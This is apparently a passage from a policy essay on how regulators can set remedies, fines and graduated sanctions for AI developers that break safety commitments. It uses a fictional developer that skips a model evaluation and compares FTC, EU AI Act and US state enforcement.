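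The AI Office's authority covers systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and systems within the largest online platforms and search engines. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions for uses such as border management and the administration of justice. The phrase in Article 101 looks like a drafting leftover because the legislators spelled out the power so fully in Article 75c, though a court could decide otherwise. If it is a leftover, the fictional developer could face daily payments over its own chatbot but not over the model inside it.

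### Surrender of profits and deletion of models

Surrender of profits takes away what a company gained from a breach, which in the fictional case would be the €90 million from the early release. A court or regulator needs legal authority to order it and a way to separate that gain from the company's other income, which is usually harder in real cases. The burden falls mainly on the company and its owners.

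The FTC has applied similar reasoning to AI models. A company that is fined for building a model from data it had no right to use still has the model, which may be worth far more than the fine. The FTC has therefore ordered such companies to delete their models. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, traces this remedy to a 2019 order against the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica, which had to delete consumers' data and any algorithms derived even partly from it.

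In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, the developer of a photo app. The company had told users that it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on, but for most of them it was on by default and they could not turn it off. It had also kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. The FTC announced that the order required Everalbum to delete those people's photos and videos, along with the models and algorithms it had developed from users' uploads, and to obtain express consent before using face recognition again. Commissioner Rohit Chopra wrote that the order made the company "forfeit the fruits of its deception", in a statement that the World Privacy Forum quotes.

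The FTC's 2022 settlement with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, concerned a weight-loss app that had collected children's data without parental consent. WW and its subsidiary Kurbo had to pay $1.5 million, delete the children's data they held without that consent, and destroy any models or algorithms built even partly from data collected from children. They also had to confirm the destruction under penalty of perjury, which is sensible because outsiders cannot easily check that every copy is gone. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) points out that the FTC had not alleged that WW used the data to train anything, and that nobody had identified a model to delete.

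The 2023 order against Rite Aid went further. The company had used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and the system's thousands of false matches led employees to follow, search and publicly accuse innocent customers. The order banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. It also required the company to delete the images and any algorithms or other products developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same.

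The Everalbum complaint was about how the company had obtained and used the material for its models. In the Rite Aid case, much of the harm came from how the company used the system. Lee's *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2026) argues that deletion has become two separate remedies, one for wrongs in creating a model and one for harm in using it, and that deletion is often inappropriate. The fictional developer's case supports the second point. The developer would have trained the same model whether or not it intended to skip the evaluation, so the breach produced only the early revenue. Deleting the model would destroy something the developer had built lawfully and deprive its customers of it.

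The FTC now seems less willing to order deletion. On 30 March 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador said that deleting data and algorithms was among "the more extreme measures", though all options remained available, according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*. The same day, the agency announced a settlement in which the dating companies OkCupid and Match Group Americas agreed to stop allegedly deceptive data practices. In June it ordered Illuminate Education, a school software company, to delete unnecessary data after a breach that exposed more than 10 million students' records (Mealey's, 2026). Neither order appears to have required the deletion of a model, so the FTC may be abandoning that remedy even though it still orders companies to delete data.

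The FTC can also undo remedies it has imposed. It has set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, a generative AI company, in what Hogan Lovells calls a rare move. The decision follows a federal policy, quoted in Mintz's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy* (2026), of reviewing past FTC orders that "unduly burden AI innovation".

### Exclusion and compensation

A government can stop buying from a company that breaks its commitments. Exclusion from public contracts protects the government as a customer and deters companies that depend on public money, but it has little effect on a developer that sells mostly to consumers. It also hurts public bodies that need the product, especially if the alternatives are worse.

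Lawmakers can extend exclusion to private customers. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers register their most advanced models with the government before release. The government would enforce this mainly by barring other businesses from using unregistered models, and secondarily by fining developers. A developer that failed to register would lose sales at once, before anyone had calculated a fine. However, its customers would have to check the register and might lose a model they wanted.

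None of this repairs the harm to victims. Courts can order compensation, companies can offer it, and a contract can promise it in advance. The amounts vary widely. *What Comes After Harm?* covers a Milan court's order that Google pay €3,800 to an entrepreneur whose reputation its autocomplete suggestions had damaged, and the delivery company DoorDash's $2.5 million settlement of a class action over misleading tipping practices. A schedule can rarely state the right sum in advance, but it can specify who may claim, who decides and how quickly the company must pay.

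Surrendered profits can sometimes pay for compensation. In May 2025 the owner of Ecommerce Empire Builders, a scheme that allegedly made false promises of large profits, agreed to turn over assets to refund consumers, according to the FTC. But the agency often lacks the power to recover money for victims. In one case over intimate images distributed without consent, it obtained an injunction but could not recover money for the victims, which its chairman said would have amounted to millions of dollars. *FTC Oversight Hearing* (2026) reports that the chairman asked Congress to restore that power. Compensation also depends on the company still having money when the claims arrive. Rite Aid, for example, was already in bankruptcy proceedings when it settled with the FTC.

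### Matching remedies to breaches

The remedies below are starting points for a schedule. They assume that the authority has the necessary legal powers.

| Breach | Suitable remedies | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Late paperwork | A short new deadline, then a daily fine | The company can end the breach itself, and the fine stops when it does. |
| False statement about safety | A public finding, a published correction and a one-off fine | People may have relied on the statement, and a later correction cannot undo the deception. |
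| Skipped evaluation | An order to run the evaluation, limits on the model until the results arrive, and surrender of the gain from early release | The order supplies the missing evidence, and the company makes no profit by skipping the test. |
| Dangerous deployment | Immediate restriction or withdrawal, compensation for victims, and a fine if the company was at fault | People remain in danger while the parties argue about blame, and a fine alone does not help those already harmed. |

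## Setting the amount of a fine in advance

A drafter who decides that a skipped evaluation should lead to a fine must also set the amount. Under a simple rule from economics, the smallest fine that deters a breach depends only on the gain from the breach and the chance of sanction, but both are hard to know beforehand.

### The smallest fine that deters

Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated an offence as a gamble. The offender makes a gain *g* in any case and pays a fine *f* only if convicted, which happens with probability *p*. On average the offence is therefore worth

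*p*(*g* − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*g* = *g* − *pf*.

A company that cares only about its average profit will comply if this figure is below zero, so the fine has to exceed *g*/*p*. In the fictional case the gain is €90 million. If there is a 30% chance that somebody discovers the breach and an authority punishes it, the fine must exceed €90 million ÷ 0.3, or €300 million. A fine equal to the €90 million gain would still leave the developer €63 million ahead on average.

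The €300 million includes any profits the developer has to surrender. If the authority takes away the €90 million, a fine of just over €210 million is enough, because the developer still loses the same total when it is caught.

The required fine depends heavily on the chance of sanction. It has to exceed €180 million if the chance is 50%, and €900 million if the chance is 10%. The authority knows how many breaches it has punished but not how many it has missed, so it can only guess at the real chance. In any case, the developer acts on its own estimate. If its managers believe they have a 10% chance of being punished, a fine of €300 million won't stop them even if the real chance is 30%.

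Doubling the chance of a sanction raises the expected fine as much as doubling the fine does, but people may not respond to the two equally. Becker showed that a higher chance of conviction deters more than an equal percentage increase in punishment if offenders like taking risks, and less if they dislike risk. Early statistical work on seven serious crimes in the United States, which Becker cites, usually found that the chance of conviction mattered more. That is weak evidence about the boards of AI companies, though a founder who has bet everything on a new technology may well like risk more than most people.

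Mistaken fines weaken deterrence too. Polinsky and Shavell (2008) explain in *Law, Public Enforcement of*, a survey of the economics of enforcement, that a company has less reason to comply if it might be fined anyway. If the developer faces a 30% chance of a fine after a breach and a 5% chance after complying, a breach raises the chance by only 25 percentage points, so the fine has to exceed €90 million ÷ 0.25, or €360 million. A vaguely worded commitment makes both kinds of mistake more likely, which raises the fine a regulator needs.

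Becker's analysis leads to an argument for setting every fine as high as possible. Finding breaches costs money, while raising a fine costs almost nothing. A €600 million fine with a 15% chance of sanction deters as much as a €300 million fine with a 30% chance, and the authority can spend less on inspectors. Polinsky and Shavell give several reasons for restraint. Rare but enormous fines burden anyone who dislikes risk. If every breach carries the maximum fine, a company about to commit a small breach has no financial reason to avoid a large one. And when a single inspection can uncover both trivial and serious breaches, the chance of discovery is the same for all of them, so fines should rise with the harm, up to the maximum.

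### Fines based on gain and fines based on harm

A fine equal to the gain divided by the chance of sanction is meant to stop the breach altogether. Polinsky and Shavell start from the harm *h* that the breach causes. They show that if the chance of detection *p* is fixed, the best fine for society is *h*/*p* plus the authority's cost of imposing it. On average, the offender then pays for the harm, so it will go ahead only if it gains more than other people lose.

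The two rules can give very different amounts. Suppose that skipping the evaluation creates a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that does €100 billion of damage. The expected harm is €100 million, so with a 30% chance of sanction the fine should be about €333 million, slightly more than the gain-based figure. If the chance of an accident is only one in ten thousand, the fine falls to about €33 million and the developer will still profit from skipping the evaluation. Experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten about the risk from a new model.

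The authority could avoid that estimate by waiting to see whether an accident happens. Polinsky and Shavell compare fining a company for keeping chemicals in a substandard tank with fining it after the tank leaks. Actual harm is often easier to measure than expected harm. But a fine for the dangerous act can be much smaller than a fine for the accident, so the company is more likely to be able to pay it. In the fictional case, the authority would choose between a fine of roughly €333 million for the skipped test and one of €100 billion after a disaster, five times the developer's annual turnover.

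*Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993) argues that mistakes in measurement are a reason to base a penalty on the victim's harm rather than the offender's gain. If the penalty equals the gain and a court values a $1,000 gain at $950, the offender keeps $50 and goes ahead, whether the harm is $2,000 or $200,000. A penalty based on harm still deters the worst acts despite much larger errors, because their harm is so far above the gain that even a poor estimate of it will exceed the gain.

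They illustrate this with a million imaginary people whose gains and harms range from $1 to $100. If the court can misjudge each by up to $1, the gain-based penalty leaves the total benefit to society 32% below the best possible level, and the harm-based penalty leaves it less than 1% below. If it can misjudge the harm by up to $25, the losses are 35% and 4% respectively.

These results assume a penalty that exactly matches the measured gain, but a drafter can add a margin for error. A schedule might set the fine at four times the extra profit that the developer made before the evaluator issued its certificate, which comes to €360 million for the fictional developer. At a 30% chance of sanction, that fine would still deter the breach if accountants underestimated the gain by less than a sixth. Lawmakers can publish such a multiple in advance without knowing what any particular breach will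 earn. The errors in the 1993 example are also small compared with a tenfold disagreement about the risk of an accident. Gain therefore seems the better base for a procedural duty such as running an evaluation, and the harm-based figure can be used to raise the fine when there is good evidence that the danger is large.

### The ceilings now in force

AI laws in the EU, California and New York mostly set maximum fines and leave the amount to be decided after a breach. Article 99 of the EU's AI Act sets three levels of maximum fine, mainly for companies that supply or use AI systems. The highest level applies to prohibited practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. Article 101 covers providers of general-purpose models. Each EU maximum is the higher of a percentage of worldwide annual turnover and a sum in euros, except that small firms get the lower of the two under Article 99. The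 last column of the table gives the probability of sanction above which the maximum fine would deter a breach that gains a company €90 million.

| Law and breach | Fine ceiling | Ceiling for the fictional developer | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 99: prohibited practices | 7% or €35 million | €1.4 billion | 6.4% |
| EU, Article 99: most other duties | 3% or €15 million | €600 million | 15% |
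| EU, Article 99: misleading information given to authorities | 1% or €7.5 million | €200 million | 45% |
| EU, Article 101: general-purpose models | 3% or €15 million | €600 million | 15% |
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation | Impossible for a single violation |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The same | Impossible for a single violation |

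For the skipped evaluation of a general-purpose model, the EU's maximum fine is high enough to deter only if the chance of sanction is above 15%. If the chance is close to 15%, the European Commission would have to impose the full amount, and at 30% it would have to impose at least half.

The euro amounts matter only for smaller companies. Three per cent of turnover reaches €15 million at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the fixed €15 million is higher, so a model provider with a turnover of €100 million could be fined 15% of its turnover.

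Under Article 99, a company that misleads the authorities can be fined at most 1% of its turnover, while the prohibited practice it is hiding could bring a fine of up to 7%. If a lie has a reasonable chance of working, this gap gives the company a reason to try it. Article 101 creates less of this incentive. According to the European Commission's consolidated text, its 3% ceiling applies both to a provider's breach and to supplying misleading information or refusing access to a model for an evaluation.

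These fines will not apply to some models at first. According to the European Commission, providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

The American ceilings are far lower. New York's RAISE Act, which covers the developers of the most advanced models, originally allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Amendments signed in March 2026 cut these limits to $1 million and $3 million, partly to bring the law closer to California's, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. Developers can be fined for failing to publish or report required information, making false statements, or breaching their own safety frameworks.

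At a 30% chance of sanction, a $1 million fine deters gains of up to $300,000. That may be enough to make a company publish a document it has already written, but is unlikely to make it delay a valuable product. Even New York's original $10 million would have deterred gains of only up to $3 million. California and New York apply their main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so $1 million is at most 0.2% of a covered company's revenue. California's ceiling applies to each violation, so the total could rise if the state proved several, but it would have to prove more than 300 to deter the skipped evaluation.

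The chance of sanction probably fell in New York along with the fines. The amendments removed the requirement for a yearly independent audit and a section protecting employees who report safety problems, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Audits and whistleblowers are two of the most likely ways to uncover a hidden breach. California never required the audit but does protect whistleblowers. But New York's new oversight office will receive regular summaries of developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, which may help it notice problems.

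New York also has one fixed penalty. A large developer that operates a model in the state without filing a disclosure statement about its ownership and contacts can be charged $1,000 a day until it files, plus the fees it owes. A year's delay would cost $365,000 in penalties. The amount is easy to calculate and probably sufficient, because a developer gains very little by withholding a list of names and addresses.

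These state ceilings may not last. Cooley noted in spring 2026 that the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws, but that both laws would remain in force unless Congress or the courts intervened.

### From a ceiling to an amount

A ceiling of €600 million still allows a fine of €1 million. To make fines more consistent, some authorities publish a method for choosing the amount. The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, sets ceilings that depend on turnover, like the AI Act, so a useful comparison is the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 04/2022 on the calculation of administrative fines under the GDPR* (2023).

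Under the guidelines, the authority first identifies the conduct it is punishing. It then grades the seriousness of the infringement and chooses a starting amount: up to 10% of the legal maximum for low seriousness, 10% to 20% for medium, and 20% to 100% for high. The authority may reduce the starting amount for a company with a turnover below €500 million. It adjusts the result for aggravating and mitigating circumstances, checks that it is within the legal maximum, and finally considers whether the fine is effective, proportionate and dissuasive.

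The guidelines give examples of each grade. A telephone company that offers the names and numbers of its 4 million customers to outside marketers, against the advice of its own data protection officer, gets a high grade. A hospital that fails to remove employees' access to patient files when they change departments gets a medium grade, because the files contain health data but the hospital was only slightly negligent and had taken other precautions. An online shop that answers 5% of its customers' requests for their data up to three months late gets a low grade.

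The Commission doesn't have to use these bands for AI fines, but they help to show what the fictional developer might expect. With a maximum of €600 million, the starting amounts would be:

| Seriousness | Starting amount | Would it deter a €90 million gain? |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Up to €60 million | No, because it is less than the gain |
| Medium | €60 million to €120 million | At the top of the band, only if the chance of sanction exceeds 75% |
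| High | €120 million to €600 million | At a 30% chance, only in the part of the band above €300 million |

The developer skipped the evaluation deliberately to make money, so its case looks more like the telephone company's than the hospital's. But its lawyers could point out that nobody was hurt, and the authority could plausibly grade the breach as medium. It would then have to multiply even the highest medium starting amount by more than 2.5 to reach a fine that deters. The guidelines allow a "deterrence multiplier". They also recognise that a fine's effect depends on how likely the authority is to impose it, but they offer no way to estimate that likelihood or include it in the calculation.

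The European Data Protection Board did not want companies to be able to work out their fines in advance. It insists that its starting amounts are not "price tags", and an authority doesn't have to disclose the exact starting amount it used. However, an authority may set fixed amounts for certain types of infringement if national law permits, and the Board recommends announcing them beforehand. A similar approach would suit AI commitments, with fixed amounts for late documents and a published range for serious breaches.

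Under the European Commission's 2006 guidelines on competition fines, the basic amount of a fine is up to 30% of the company's yearly sales of the products involved, multiplied by the number of years the infringement lasted. For cartels, the Commission adds 15% to 25% of a year's sales of those products, however short the infringement was. This method reflects the size of the affected business more closely than total turnover does, which matters for a company that earns most of its money outside AI.

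It works less well for a short breach with lasting benefits. Suppose the fictional developer sells €1 billion of access to the model each year in the relevant market, and the breach lasts six months. The basic amount is then at most €150 million, which deters a breach that gains €90 million only if the chance of sanction is above 60%. The competition guidelines let the Commission raise a fine so that it exceeds the company's improper gain, where it can estimate that gain, but €150 million already exceeds the €90 million gain here. The required fine is higher, at €300 million, because it also allows for breaches that nobody discovers.

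The Commission does not appear to have published a comparable method for fines under the AI Act. Its implementing regulation of July 2026 gives a provider at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings and limits the answer to 50 pages, but contains no method for calculating a fine. Article 101 requires fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" and lists factors for the Commission to consider, such as the gravity and duration of the infringement, but does not set out how to turn these factors into a sum. The Commission may prefer to develop a method from its first few cases. Until it does, a provider has little basis for predicting whether the fine for skipping an evaluation would be €20 million or €500 million.

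Delay can also reduce the effective size of a fine. The European Commission has five years after the conduct ends to fine a provider. Steps such as a request for documents restart that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time in court. For a developer that discounts future money at 10% a year, a €600 million fine due in five years is equivalent to a cost of about €373 million today. The chance of sanction would then have to exceed 24%, instead of 15%, to deter the breach.

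The turnover rule works in the opposite direction for a fast-growing company. EU courts have held in competition cases that the relevant turnover is from the year before the fining decision, and the Data Protection Board reads the GDPR the same way. If this reading also applies to Article 101, which has similar wording, and the fictional developer doubles its turnover to €40 billion before the decision, its ceiling will double to €1.2 billion.

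### Companies that cannot pay

A fine or damages award cannot take more than a company has. A company that could owe more than its assets are worth has less reason to be careful, because somebody else will bear part of the loss. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, which Shavell (2005) discusses in *Liability for Accidents*.

Suppose the fictional developer has assets of €30 billion and would have to compensate everyone hurt by the €100 billion accident. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of the accident, the expected harm is €100 million. That is more than the €90 million gain from releasing the model early, so a developer that had to pay in full would wait for the evaluation. But this developer can lose only €30 billion, which makes its expected loss €30 million, so it releases the model early. Raising the damages to €200 billion would not change its decision.

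A fine for skipping the test avoids much of this difficulty, since the developer can afford €333 million. Smaller developers may not be able to afford an equivalent fine, and authorities sometimes reduce fines for this reason. The Data Protection Board's guidelines allow such reductions only in exceptional circumstances. The company has to provide five years of financial data along with projections, and show that the fine would endanger its survival and make its assets lose all or most of their value. Making a loss is not enough, because a reduction would then give badly run companies an advantage over their competitors. Many AI developers would find these conditions hard to meet even if they had never made a profit, because their assets would keep much of their value if another company would readily buy the models and keep them running.

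Compulsory insurance is another way to increase the money backing a commitment. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when it would also make AI developers more careful. The risk is moral hazard, where a company may take less care because someone else pays for its accidents. An insurer can counter this by charging risky developers more, monitoring them, making them pay the first part of any loss, or refusing cover unless they follow certain safety practices. Insurance reduces harm only if these measures outweigh the moral hazard.

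Trout describes some insurers that enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, and others that charged too little to win customers or encouraged clients to make a show of compliance and hide information. Trout argues that insurance could be of great benefit for advanced AI because developers are racing for market share and their founders tend to be overconfident. Developers can also be less cautious if they expect a government rescue.

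Trout does not expect a suitable insurance market to form without government intervention, and proposes a law requiring developers to insure against catastrophes but not routine losses, preferably with one specialised insurer that they might own jointly. The law would not allow them to use "pure captives", insurers owned by the company they insure, because that company would still bear the risk. A jointly owned insurer would give each developer a financial interest in its competitors' safety, but would have very few past catastrophes from which to calculate premiums. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research.

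A remedy schedule should distinguish insurance for compensation from insurance for fines. Victims benefit if an insurer can pay when the developer cannot. But if the policy also covers the €300 million fine, the developer loses little by skipping the evaluation, unless the insurer notices and raises the premium.

### When a fine looks like a price

Under the deterrence rule, a company's only reason to comply is to avoid the fine. Companies have other reasons, including conscience, reputation and uncertainty about what an authority might do. A published fine can weaken these reasons, as may have happened at the day-care centres in Haifa. Nobody has shown, however, that AI companies behave like the parents there.

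To include this possible effect in the formula, let *s* be the value that a company places on its other reasons to comply, and *s*′ their value after the fine is announced. The announcement adds an expected cost of *pf* but removes *s* − *s*′. If *pf* is smaller than *s* − *s*′, the company has less reason to comply than before, so low fines are the most likely to do damage. At a 30% chance of sanction, California's maximum fine adds an expected cost of $300,000 per violation. If managers conclude from the size of the fine that breaking their safety framework is a minor matter, *s* − *s*′ could easily be greater than that. The same law may also strengthen the other reasons to comply, because developers have to publish their frameworks and outsiders can then accuse them of specific failures.

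In Polinsky and Shavell's analysis, a harm-based fine is supposed to work as a price. A company that gains more from the breach than others lose should pay the fine and carry on. This is reasonable for a late form, because everyone knows roughly how much harm the delay does. It makes much less sense for a skipped safety evaluation, because the evaluation is meant to find out how much harm the model could do. A developer that skips it lacks the information to decide whether the fine is worth paying.

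## Arranging graduated sanctions

A developer that releases several models a year can break the same promise several times, so a remedy schedule has to state the remedy for a second or third breach. Graduated sanctions start mild and become heavier as breaches grow more serious or more frequent. Most arguments for them go back to research on villages that shared pastures and irrigation canals, and to a theory of how regulators should treat companies.

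### Ostrom and the long-lived commons

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied shared resources that overuse can ruin, such as fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. In the 1990 book *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom compared communities that had managed such resources successfully, some for centuries, with others that had failed or were struggling. Ostrom drew eight design principles from the successful ones. According to the fifth, people who break the rules are likely to face sanctions from other users, or from officials who answer to the users, and these sanctions are graduated according to the seriousness and context of the offence.

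The first penalty was often small. In some Japanese villages, a guard who caught someone breaking the rules for using common land could demand cash and saké. The villages kept far harsher measures in reserve, up to banishment.

Ostrom's explanation is that most people will follow a rule if they believe others are following it too. A small fine reminds the offender that someone is watching and reassures everyone else that cheats get caught. A large fine on someone who broke the rule once, while in unusual difficulty, may make that person resentful and less willing to comply in future.

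*Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026), a review, contrasts this approach with the "grim trigger" of game theory, in which a single breach ends cooperation for good. It expresses graduated sanctions as

*S<sub>t</sub>* = *f*(*n<sub>t</sub>*),

where *S<sub>t</sub>* is the sanction at time *t*, *n<sub>t</sub>* is the number of earlier breaches, and *f* increases with that number. The formula leaves out the seriousness of the breach, which was part of Ostrom's principle.

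*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) analysed 91 studies and found Ostrom's principles well supported. This is weaker evidence for graduated sanctions in particular, because a community that has them may also have good monitoring and clear boundaries, and any of these could explain its survival. Much of the evidence also covers fairly short periods.

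Ostrom's villagers often chose their own sanctions, which may have made them easier to accept. In *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources*, Van Klingeren and Buskens (2024) used a laboratory experiment to compare graduated with strict sanctions among people sharing a resource. They also considered whether the participants chose the sanctions themselves. An AI developer facing a fine from Brussels is in a different position from both groups. It may never have agreed to the rule, it can gain millions from a breach, and its competitors cannot see its internal tests.

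### Responsive regulation and its pyramid

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite developed a similar idea for companies in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Regulators had long argued about whether to punish companies or persuade them. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed that a regulator should normally try persuasion first and punish if that fails.

Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* arranges a regulator's possible responses in a pyramid. From base to top, they are persuasion, a warning letter, a civil penalty, a criminal penalty, suspension of the company's licence and permanent loss of the licence. The pyramid narrows because the regulator should need each response less often than the one below it. The UK figures that Macrory collected have roughly this shape, with far more warning letters than prosecutions.

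The argument depends on the regulator not knowing what motivates a particular company. Some companies want to obey the law and would resent punishment for an honest mistake, while others comply only when it is in their interest. A regulator that starts with persuasion keeps the goodwill of the first kind and can still punish the second. The top of the pyramid matters even if the regulator rarely uses it, because a company is more likely to listen to an official who could close it down.

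Not every AI authority has such a pyramid. The European Commission can move from an informal dialogue to a fine or the withdrawal of a model. California can seek fines under SB 53, but the maximum is low and developers need no licence that the state could revoke, so its officials have little to bargain with.

Robert Baldwin and Julia Black argued in 2008 that regulators sometimes need to skip steps in the pyramid, especially when a risk is catastrophic. They also noted that returning to persuasion can be hard after punishment has damaged the relationship. A regulator that inspects thousands of small firms may not see the same one often enough to escalate at all. That problem is smaller for advanced AI, which has few developers and frequent releases, but a developer could still use months of friendly discussion to keep selling a model that breaches a commitment.

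Close cooperation can also make a regulator too sympathetic to the company. To counter this, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public-interest groups the same information as the regulator and a place in the negotiations. For AI commitments, that could mean letting an outside evaluator see the warning letters.

### Escalation under the US Clean Air Act

Air pollution regulation provides detailed evidence about escalating enforcement against companies. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) classifies a plant as compliant, a regular violator or a "high priority violator". A plant can enter the top category through one grave violation, such as operating without a required permit, or through repeated smaller ones. It then faces more inspections, higher fines and deadlines for repairs, and it can leave the category only after resolving every outstanding violation.

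One Texas oil refinery entered the top category in 2011, when a valve that should have been open caused a leak of benzene and other chemicals. The next year it was fined for a minor release, and the fine was double that for an earlier release of the same kind. The refinery left the category in 2013 after two investments in pollution control.

Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated how much this system achieves. Their data cover about 108,000 plants in seven polluting industries from 2007 to 2013. An earlier version of the paper gives these averages for each quarter:

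| Status of the plant | Chance of inspection | Average fine | Chance of a new violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| In compliance | 8.5% | $40 | 0.3% |
| Regular violator | 23.4% | $610 | 3.2% |
| High priority violator | 39.6% | $8,050 | 9.3% |

The table alone cannot show that escalation works, since the worst plants would receive more fines under almost any system. Blundell and colleagues therefore built a model in which each violating plant decides every quarter whether to invest in pollution control. They inferred from the plants' actual decisions how burdensome investment, fines and inspections were to them, and then simulated other policies.

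In one simulation, regular and high priority violators paid the same fines. If total fines stayed constant, pollution damage rose by 164%. To keep the damage constant instead, the EPA would have needed to raise fines by 519%. In the earlier version, which has slightly different estimates, ending the escalation of fines while keeping their total constant also produced nearly 23 times as many high priority violators. Making the escalation steeper had only a small effect.

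Escalation helps partly because the EPA does not know what repairs will cost each plant. Plants with cheap repairs make them while fines are still low, and those with expensive repairs wait until they reach the top category, so the EPA never has to impose heavy fines on everyone.

These figures come from simulations that assume plants correctly understand how the EPA will treat them, and Blundell and colleagues lack detailed pollution data for most of their observations. In their model, violations happen by chance, as when a valve fails, and the plant decides only whether to invest in fixing the problem. A mild first response has little downside for the regulator in that setting, because the plant didn't choose to commit the violation. The study therefore supports escalation after accidents and careless lapses better than after a deliberate breach, such as the fictional developer's decision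 to skip its evaluation.

### When a mild first step fails

Suppose the schedule sets a first fine of €100 million for skipping an evaluation, and skipping it brings the developer €90 million. If the chance of sanction is 30%, the fine costs the developer €30 million on average, so the developer can expect to come out €60 million ahead.

After the first sanction, the authority watches the developer closely. A second breach carries a 90% chance of a €300 million fine, or €270 million on average, which is three times the gain. The developer will now comply, but breaching is profitable until the authority first catches it.

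If the developer skips the evaluation at every release, it will be caught after about 3.3 releases on average (1 ÷ 0.3). By then it will have gained €300 million and will have to pay €100 million, and the public will have used three or four models that nobody outside the company has tested.

The second step deters mainly through closer scrutiny. At a 90% chance of sanction, any fine above €100 million would deter a €90 million gain, so the authority could have set the second fine almost as low as the first. The Clean Air Act system also combines larger fines with more frequent inspections. If an authority could watch every developer this closely from the start, mild first fines would do much less harm, but the authority would lose the savings that make graduated sanctions attractive.

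The first sanction should therefore depend on the gravity of the breach as well as on the developer's record. In the notation of the earlier formula, the sanction becomes *f*(*g*, *n*), where *g* is the gravity of the current breach and *n* the number of earlier ones. A schedule for the fictional developer might look like this:

| Breach | First time | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A report arrives a few days late | A new deadline and no fine | A daily fine |
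| An evaluation has gaps because of carelessness | An order to complete it and a moderate fine | A larger fine, and outside supervision of the next evaluation |
| The developer deliberately skips an evaluation | A fine of four times the gain, or €360 million | A fine of up to the €600 million ceiling, and no release without the authority's approval |

The €360 million fine is large enough to deter even a first deliberate breach, while careless developers still get a chance to improve. The schedule relies on the authority to distinguish carelessness from intent, and a dishonest developer will claim to have been careless. The authority could reduce this problem by treating any release without a certificate as deliberate unless the developer proves otherwise.

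### Marginal deterrence and irreversible harm

A schedule that starts too high creates the opposite problem. The economist George Stigler pointed out in 1970 that if a thief loses a hand for stealing $5, the thief may as well steal $5,000. Stigler called the missing incentive marginal deterrence. It requires a heavier expected punishment for each worse offence.

It is hard to set fines that deter concealment, because concealment lowers the chance of being sanctioned. Suppose a developer that has skipped an evaluation can cut that chance from 30% to 10% by forging the test records. At 30%, the €360 million fine for skipping costs it €108 million on average. To make forgery the worse choice, the combined fine for skipping and forging would have to exceed €1.08 billion (€108 million ÷ 0.1). If total fines in a case are capped at €600 million, no permitted fine is large enough. Even if the fine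 for skipping were reduced to just over €300 million, the least that deters it, the combined fine would have to exceed €900 million. The schedule therefore needs another remedy for forgery, such as a personal penalty for the executive who signed the records or a ban on selling the model.

Some harm cannot be undone. If a developer publishes the weights of a model that can help people build biological weapons, a warning letter or the threat of a heavier sanction next time is useless. The developer may also be unable to pay an enormous fine.

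A drafter can apply graduated sanctions to reversible breaches that occur before a model's weights are published, such as a late risk report or a minor security gap. Each gives the authority a chance to respond while the weights are still secret. Publishing the weights should require approval, and the authority should be able to stop publication without a prior warning. The drafter should not also attach the heaviest sanction to the early breaches, because a developer that expected to lose its whole business over a late report would have less reason to avoid a more serious breach.

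### Repeats, records and stepping down

New York's RAISE Act, which triples its maximum fine after a first violation, is a simple example of a schedule that depends on a company's record. Such a schedule has to define what counts as a repeat violation. Counting only earlier breaches involving the same model would let a developer clear its record with every release, while counting every earlier breach could make a minor mistake a major case because the company once filed a form late. A sensible middle course would count earlier breaches of similar gravity by any company in the same group, whichever model they involved.

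If an authority discovers several breaches at once by a developer it has never warned, it seems fair to treat them all as first breaches, because the developer has had no opportunity to correct itself. But the authority should still fine each one. Suppose that catching the developer exposes all its past breaches, and that each brings the €100 million fine from the weak schedule. A developer with two undiscovered breaches then faces a 30% chance of paying €300 million if it commits a third. The average cost is €90 million, the same as the gain, so the third breach is no longer profitable. The first two still are, which is another reason to set the first fine higher.

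A permanent record of breaches gives a developer little reason to improve, while a very short-lived one lets it time its breaches. If a developer releases four models a year and its record expires after six months, it can comply for two releases, then breach again and face only the mildest sanction. The drafter could require both a period of time and a number of properly evaluated releases, perhaps three years and six models, before a breach is removed from the record.

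Past violations can also count for less over time. To summarise a plant's history, Blundell and colleagues reduced the weight of each violation by 10% a quarter, so that it counted for about two thirds after a year. This was a statistical measure, not an EPA rule, but it predicted inspections and fines. The EPA requires a plant to fix all its violations before it leaves the top category. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be to complete the missing evaluation, correct the process that failed and then pass a set number of supervised releases.

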